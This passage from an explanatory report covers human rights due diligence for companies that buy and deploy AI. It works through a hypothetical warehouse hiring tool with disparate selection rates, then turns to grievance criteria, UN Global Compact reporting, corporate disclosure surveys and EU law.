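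Procurement conditions work best when buyers set them before signing, while the vendor still wants the sale. Several small buyers could agree on a short list of minimum terms, as long as they stay within competition law. If every vendor refuses, each buyer can still control how it uses the software, which requires no leverage over the vendor. The bakery chain, for example, could let the software suggest shifts and leave the final rota to a manager who knows which employees care for children.

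### Testing, human oversight and tracking

The vendor's test results are a reasonable place to start, but they may cover different people, jobs or languages from the deployer's. The deployer can test the system on its own past cases, or run it alongside its existing process without letting the results affect anyone. For AI that screens business partners, the Working Group recommends examining the training data, testing for bias, introducing systems gradually, and deliberately trying to make them fail. The same checks suit a hiring or lending tool. An overall accuracy score is not enough, because a system can be right for most people and consistently wrong for a small group.

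To set up human oversight, the company has to decide which decisions a person will review and how much power that person has. Reviewing only approvals would leave every wrongful rejection in place, but a person who reviews everything may have too little time for each decision. A recruiter who must confirm 3,000 rejections in an eight-hour day, for example, has less than ten seconds for each. The company could automate clear acceptances and give its reviewers enough time for rejections, along with the authority to overrule the system. If they almost never overrule it, the company should find out whether the system is very good or the reviewers have stopped checking its decisions.

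The Working Group cites the staffing company Adecco, which aims to keep a human involved in decisions such as recruitment and dismissal. According to the UN Global Compact, only 13 per cent of companies in a Thomson Reuters Foundation survey had a policy to ensure human oversight of AI.

Tracking begins once the system is in use. H&M, the clothing retailer, uses a checklist to review all its AI projects and regularly reviews each product after deployment. The Compact's April guide suggests surveying workers, auditing suppliers and talking to customers. As with a developer's safeguards, the company should measure harm to people rather than count completed checklists. It should also test again whenever the vendor updates the model. Workers can help with this if they have a formal role. In Spain, the delivery company Just Eat signed a collective agreement in 2021 that created a commission to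 supervise changes to its algorithms.

### A worked example: the hiring tool

In a hypothetical example, an employer buys a tool to screen applicants for warehouse jobs and receives 2,000 applications from each of two groups, A and B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Shortlisted | 600 | 360 |
| Selection rate | 30% | 18% |

Group B's rate divided by group A's is 18 ÷ 30, or 0.6. At group A's rate, the tool would have shortlisted 600 people from group B instead of 360, or 240 more. Chance is a very poor explanation for the difference, because with this many applicants, random variation would typically separate the two rates by about 1.4 percentage points, and they are 12 points apart.

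If the employer can interview only 960 applicants, equal interview rates would give each group 480 places, so group B would gain 120 and group A would lose 120. The gap of 240 therefore does not mean that the tool wronged 240 identifiable people.

The employer also cannot tell from the totals why the gap arose. Suppose the tool rejects everyone with a break in their work history, which leaves 1,200 people in group A and 720 in group B, and then shortlists half of each group, or 600 and 360 people. Rejecting everyone without a forklift licence could produce the same totals. A warehouse may need licensed drivers, but a career break is a poor guide to whether someone can do the job. The employer has to know which rule the tool applied and whether the job requires it. It could submit pairs of applications that differ only in the career break, and ask recruiters to read a sample of rejections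 without seeing the tool's scores.

For nearly 50 years, US employers and agencies have used federal guidelines that set a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, according to Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026). In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of employment discrimination law. The employment regulator's agenda projected a final decision in November on rescinding parts of them, according to the National Law Review. *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* argues that employers can be liable for such disparities even without the guidelines. Under the Guiding Principles, the employer should investigate a ratio of 0.6 whatever US law requires.

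How each company is involved depends on what the investigation finds:

| Source of the gap | Employer | Vendor |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor's model learned to reject people with career breaks | Cause | Contribute |
| The employer added a career-break filter against the vendor's advice | Cause | Directly linked |
| The job genuinely requires a forklift licence | No discrimination shown | No discrimination shown |

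The employer fits the "cause" category because it decides whom to interview. Arguably, both companies contribute to the harm in the first case, since the rejections required the vendor's model as well as the employer's decision. The distinction makes little practical difference to the employer, which must stop the harm and help to remedy it either way.

The distinction matters more for the vendor. B-Tech guidance in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Taking action to address human rights risks related to end use* advises technology companies to keep activities such as product design, promotion and licensing from contributing to harm. A vendor that built the career-break rule into its model therefore cannot shift responsibility to the employer that switched it on.

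The employer should suspend automatic rejections as soon as it sees the gap, because waiting for a full explanation would expose more applicants to the same rule. If the rule was unjustified, people should reread the 2,080 applications it excluded, 800 from group A and 1,280 from group B. The employer should tell those applicants what happened and reconsider them while jobs remain open. The vendor should correct the model, warn other customers who use it, and help remedy the harm. If the employer added the filter, the vendor should press the employer to remove it and could disable that option if the employer refuses.

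Masaar's *Digital Decisions, Tangible Consequences* (2026) points out that a rejected applicant may be unable to tell whether the system's design or the employer's use of it led to the rejection, while the technology company controls the data, the performance measures and the records. The employer therefore needs a contract that gives it access to those records.

### Using AI to carry out due diligence

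Companies also buy AI to do due diligence, usually to find risks among thousands of suppliers. In *Identifying and mitigating human rights risks in supply chains*, the UN Global Compact describes a Think Lab it set up, which brings together business practitioners, human rights experts, UN bodies and civil society. The Think Lab's report, *Leveraging Technological Solutions for Human Rights Due Diligence*, draws on lessons from 25 companies and organisations. It covers tools ranging from internal management systems to satellite monitoring and platforms that collect workers' views, and advises using technology to complement due diligence, not replace it.

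The Working Group largely agrees. It accepts that AI can give small companies without compliance staff a starting point, but says a company cannot hand over its responsibilities, including consulting people, to a tool. NomoGaia (2026) also considers software platforms useful for a first screening of risks but incomplete as due diligence.

Galit Sarfaty makes a more basic criticism in *Corporate Accountability by Algorithm* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, November 2026), arguing that these tools determine what counts as a human rights risk, how severe it is and which risks come first. In Sarfaty's view, technology firms thereby help to interpret what due diligence means through their proprietary models, and consultation with affected people loses importance. The argument rests on interviews and on case studies of two providers, Sayari and Assent. Such evidence can show how providers make these judgements,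 but not how often their customers accept the results without question.

An AI tool that ranks suppliers by counting news reports of abuse could mislead. Suppose there are ten reports about a factory with an active union and a free local press, and none about a factory in a country where the police break up unions. The tool would rank the first factory as more dangerous, though workers at the second may face far worse abuse and be unable to report it.

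Human consultants also decide what counts as a risk, and they cannot examine thousands of suppliers a week. Sarfaty's criticism is strongest where the customer cannot see or change the tool's judgements. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Why we need critical analysis and a human rights centred approach* suggests that companies ask why they are using a tool and what method and data it uses. If a vendor refused to answer, a company would have good reason not to use the vendor's scores to set priorities.

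Companies may also be tempted to rely on the software for all of their due diligence. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Growing concerns over pitfalls of digital & AI tool use* describes worries that vendors market tools as a complete solution, and that polished dashboards take priority over the experience of the people at risk. A company can guard against this by visiting some of the suppliers that its tool rates as safe and speaking to workers away from their managers. If it finds serious abuses there, it should stop relying on the tool's ratings to decide which suppliers to investigate.

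## Remedy, reporting and evidence of compliance

Even careful due diligence will miss some harms. A company owes remedy only for harm it has caused or contributed to. Under Guiding Principle 22, it should provide that remedy, or cooperate in providing it, through a legitimate process such as a court or its own complaints procedure.

Remedy can be an apology, the return of what someone lost, rehabilitation, compensation or a guarantee that the harm will not recur. According to the UN Global Compact's *Communication on Progress (CoP) Guidebook* (2026), companies should not carry on as before and simply pay for the damage, because money may be inadequate when harm is irreversible. In the hiring example, an applicant whom the tool wrongly excluded lost a chance of an interview rather than a guaranteed job. Lost wages are therefore hard to calculate, and prompt reconsideration is usually worth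 more than compensation.

A weakness of Principle 22 is that it relies on the company to identify its own involvement in harm. An employer that never compares its rejection rates may never find anything to remedy. Due diligence requires the employer to look for such harm, and complaints can reveal what it missed.

### Eight criteria for a grievance mechanism

Guiding Principle 31 sets eight criteria for an effective non-judicial grievance mechanism. The last applies only to mechanisms that companies run or join, and the others apply to state-run ones as well.

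| Criterion | Meaning | For an applicant rejected by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | People trust it, and someone answers for its fairness | The manager who chose the tool does not judge the complaint |
| Accessible | People know about it and can get help using it | The rejection email links to it and gives a phone number |
| Predictable | The steps and rough deadlines are clear | A person reviews the case before the employer fills the job |
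| Equitable | Complainants can get the information and advice they need | The applicant learns which rule or score led to the rejection |
| Transparent | Complainants hear about progress, and the public can see how well it works | The employer publishes how many rejections it reviewed and reversed |
| Rights-compatible | Outcomes meet human rights standards | A shopping voucher does not settle a discrimination complaint |
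| A source of learning | The company uses complaints to prevent new ones | Several complaints about career breaks lead to a test of that rule |
| Based on dialogue | The company consults users on the design and seeks agreed solutions | Unions and disability groups help to plan the process |

The equitable criterion is probably the hardest to meet with AI, because an employer without access to the vendor's records may not know why the tool rejected someone. The employer should not make applicants give up their right to sue in return for a review, since the Guiding Principles do not allow a company's mechanism to block access to the courts.

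Companies can adapt a complaints mechanism they already have. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights cites Accenture, which gives staff and others a procedure for raising concerns about its AI systems. The example comes from another organisation's submission and does not include how many complaints Accenture received or upheld. The Working Group adds that an independent body can make a mechanism seem more neutral, which would matter to an applicant whose complaint is otherwise heard by the company that rejected her.

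### What blocks remedy

Many people do not know that a company used AI on them. An applicant who receives a standard rejection email has no reason to complain about a tool she has never heard of. The Working Group therefore wants companies and public bodies to notify people before and after they use AI, and points to a Canadian directive that requires notice of automated decisions.

Harm is also hard to document. In the hiring example, one rejection proves very little, because the unfairness only appears when someone compares the two groups' selection rates. The applicant usually has to prove her case, but the employer holds those figures.

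The Working Group recommends that states shift the burden of proof for AI-related harm to businesses and public authorities. An employer, for example, would then have to show that its hiring tool treated an applicant fairly. This makes sense because the employer has the data or can demand it from its vendor.

The proposal does not specify what the applicant must show first. If she had to show nothing, the employer might have to defend thousands of ordinary rejections. EU equality law has a workable compromise, in which the claimant presents facts that suggest discrimination and the employer must then disprove it. But the applicant would still need those facts, so shifting the burden would help most if employers also had to disclose that they use AI and publish selection rates.

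Even a well-documented complaint needs a body that can act on it, and the Working Group finds that existing bodies often lack money and enforcement powers. A few states have set up digital rights units within their human rights institutions. Courts are starting to deal with automated decisions. In the *Schufa* case of 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A hiring vendor whose scores largely determine who gets an interview could face a similar argument.

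### The Communication on Progress

Participants in the Global Compact report each year through the Communication on Progress. The chief executive or an appointed representative signs a standard statement of support, and the company completes a questionnaire, uploads a sustainability report, or both. About 70 per cent of participants completed the questionnaire in 2025, according to *UNGC CoP 2026*, an article by the sustainability consultant Coral Andrade (2026).

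The human rights questions follow the Guiding Principles fairly closely. A company selects up to six topics where its business has the most significant impact on people. For each, it reports its policy, whom it consulted, how it tries to prevent harm, how it tracks progress and whether it provided remedy. It can decline to answer the remedy question if the matter is legally sensitive.

The questionnaire groups digital security, privacy and data protection into one topic and has no question specifically about AI, so an AI developer can complete it without discussing its models. A developer that selects no optional topics answers only on the compulsory labour and gender topics. The UN Global Compact does list the OECD's AI guidance and a course on AI and human rights as further reading.

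Some of the UN Global Compact's advice on the form also fits badly with the Guiding Principles. It tells participants that a company that has rated a business partner low-risk is unlikely to go on to due diligence, and that small firms may lack the budget for it. Under the Guiding Principles, assessing the partner is already part of due diligence, and small firms are not exempt.

According to the UN Global Compact's *Communication on Progress Questionnaire* page, the Compact does not score or rank the answers. The form asks whether a third party has assured the data, but a company can answer no. Real Outdoor Food's submission (2025) includes the Compact's standard disclaimer that the success stories are self-reported and that the Compact has not independently verified them.

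The UN Global Compact's 2026 reporting deadline was 31 July, and it now labels companies that missed it "non-communicating" on their public profiles. It will remove any that still have not reported by 31 December, according to its *Communication on Progress 2026 Step-by-Step Submission Guide* (2026). Coral Andrade adds that the Compact publishes the names of the companies it removes, and that they must submit a questionnaire and a new letter from their chief executive to rejoin.

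This penalty is for failing to report, not for poor conduct. A company can answer the question on human rights policy with "No, and we have no plans to develop a policy" and still meet the reporting requirement.

### What AI developers publish

Participants' reports normally appear on their public profiles, where anyone can look up a participating developer such as Microsoft, which joined in 2006. But membership is a poor guide to a developer's conduct.

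Under Guiding Principle 21, which is a better test, a company whose operations pose risks of severe harm should report formally on how it addresses them, in enough detail for outsiders to judge whether its response to a particular harm was adequate. It may withhold details that would endanger people or breach legitimate commercial confidentiality.

Large technology companies have published some information about their human rights work. Meta adopted a human rights policy based on the Guiding Principles in 2021 and released its first human rights report in 2022. In 2019 Google released a summary of BSR's human rights assessment of a tool that recognises celebrities' faces. Such a summary can show which risks the assessor found, but outsiders also need to know what the company changed and whether the changes worked.

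OpenAI and Anthropic publish system cards, which describe how they tested a new model and what safeguards they added. These cover part of what the Guiding Principles require, since testing for dangerous behaviour is one way to identify harm. But they focus on the model and are not designed to show how the company treats the workers who label its data, whom it consulted, or how an injured person can obtain remedy.

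The Danish fund LD Fonde (2026) includes greater transparency about human rights impact assessments among the subjects it raises with Alphabet, Google's parent company. This does not show which assessments Alphabet has carried out privately.

### The 2026 company survey

The broadest evidence on corporate practice is Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (March 2026). It covers 2,972 companies in 11 sectors and combines public disclosures with a company survey, according to Digital Watch's *Corporate AI governance gaps highlighted in UNESCO report*. Because it covers so many sectors, it is more informative about companies that use AI than about the few that build leading models.

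Digital Watch's *Responsible AI gaps highlighted in UNESCO and Thomson Reuters Foundation report* describes a study which found that 44 per cent of companies had an AI strategy, but only 10 per cent publicly committed to an AI governance framework. The study also found that 13 per cent had a human oversight policy and only 5 per cent carried out ethical impact assessments. Eco-Business' *Asia demonstrates least transparency on AI safeguards for workers* reports that 7 per cent of 1,279 companies in Asia disclosed measures to protect workers from AI risks.

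Thomson Reuters writes that 72 per cent of companies "conduct no AI impact assessments", but the study relies heavily on public disclosures, so it cannot establish that. Some companies may assess their systems without publishing the results, perhaps because their lawyers fear that a disclosed risk could be used against them.

Disclosure can also make a company look better than it is. Suppose one employer publishes a human oversight policy but gives its recruiters no time to apply it, while another has no written policy but reads every application carefully. Only the first would count as having a policy, although the second treats applicants better. Disclosure data cannot show whether a safeguard works, how many people AI has harmed, or whether any of them received remedy.

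The low figures still matter because, under the Guiding Principles, companies should communicate how they address harm. A company with severe risks that publishes nothing has failed at that step, whatever it does in private. Companies that use AI only for harmless tasks, such as sorting invoices, have much less to report. A more useful survey would separate these uses from high-risk ones such as hiring and lending, then check a sample of companies' claims by interviewing the people affected.

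### The dispute over voluntary standards

Critics accuse some Compact participants of "bluewashing", or using the UN's name to improve their image without improving their conduct. The UN's own Joint Inspection Unit warned in 2010 that weak entry criteria and the lack of effective monitoring put the UN's reputation at risk.

Some evidence supports the criticism. *"Bluewashing" the Firm?* (Berliner and Prakash, 2015) followed almost 3,000 US companies from 2000 to 2010. Compact members did worse than non-members on costly and fundamental measures of performance, and improved only on more superficial ones. The study is not conclusive for AI, because its data cover only US companies and end before the Guiding Principles came into use. Companies with more to hide may also have been keener to join, so joining did not necessarily make them worse. But the results give little reason to treat membership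 as a sign of good conduct.

The Compact's main reply to critics is that it exists to help companies improve and was never meant to replace the law. In a statement on EU legislation, the UN Global Compact supported a "smart mix" of voluntary and mandatory measures and described yearly reporting as part of its accountability framework. Its support for binding rules answers the charge that it offers companies a way to avoid them. Admitting companies with poor records is also reasonable, since they have the most to improve.

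Nobody has to verify the reports that participants submit to the Compact, so "accountability" is too generous a word for them. The Compact could answer its critics better by auditing a random sample of reports each year and publishing the errors. This would cost money and might drive some participants away, but membership would be more credible for those that stayed.

The criticism applies less to the Guiding Principles, which have no members and offer no logo. A company can still cite them in its policy and then ignore them, but it cannot point to membership as evidence that it follows them.

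### What law adds

Law can make the assessments and notices in voluntary standards mandatory. Article 27 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires some users of high-risk AI to assess its effects on fundamental rights before first use. The requirement covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or price life and health insurance.

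A private warehouse operator would normally fall outside Article 27, even though the Act classes recruitment tools as high-risk. It would still have to tell applicants that it uses such a tool, and a rejected applicant could ask it to explain the tool's role in the decision. Those two rules address the first obstacle to remedy more directly than an impact assessment would. Most of the Act's high-risk rules were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying those for uses such as recruitment to December 2027 at the latest.

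The Working Group criticised the Act in May 2025 for allowing companies to export AI systems that the EU bans at home, and for setting no clear limits on what a deployer may do after completing an assessment. It also objected that public interest organisations could not lodge complaints. This objection seems too strong, because Article 85 allows any person or organisation with grounds to suspect a breach to complain to a national market surveillance authority.

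The EU's due diligence directive, also adopted in 2024, requires large companies to address harm to human rights and the environment. In December 2025 EU negotiators agreed to limit it to EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover, and to foreign companies with that turnover inside the EU. They postponed compliance to July 2029 and dropped the EU-wide rules on civil liability, so victims would have to rely on national law.

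Even for the companies it covers, the directive is narrower than the Guiding Principles. It deals mainly with a company's own operations, its suppliers and the distribution of its products, and largely leaves out what customers do with those products. The Guiding Principles would require a developer of facial recognition software to examine how a police force uses it, but the developer could comply with the directive without doing so.

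States also have duties as regulators and buyers. In its standard tender terms, Chile asks AI suppliers for measures of statistical fairness and an analysis of bias. The Netherlands set up a public register of government algorithms in 2022 after controversy over a system for detecting benefit fraud. The Working Group stresses that mistakes by a state can be particularly severe because people can rarely opt out of public services as they might leave a business.

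OHCHR developed these duties in a report published on 18 June 2026. According to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights*, the report recommends that states prohibit or refrain from using AI in high-risk settings where they cannot effectively reduce the danger, and that they require independent human rights assessments when buying AI. It also recommends that states guarantee a right to contest AI-assisted decisions and stop excessive trade secrecy claims from blocking access to justice.

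CADE reports that, besides its proposals for government systems, OHCHR wants states to require due diligence from companies throughout the AI supply chain, including developers, data brokers, infrastructure providers and deployers. Such laws would cover many companies that the EU's directive leaves out, but OHCHR can only recommend them, and governments would have to pass and enforce them.
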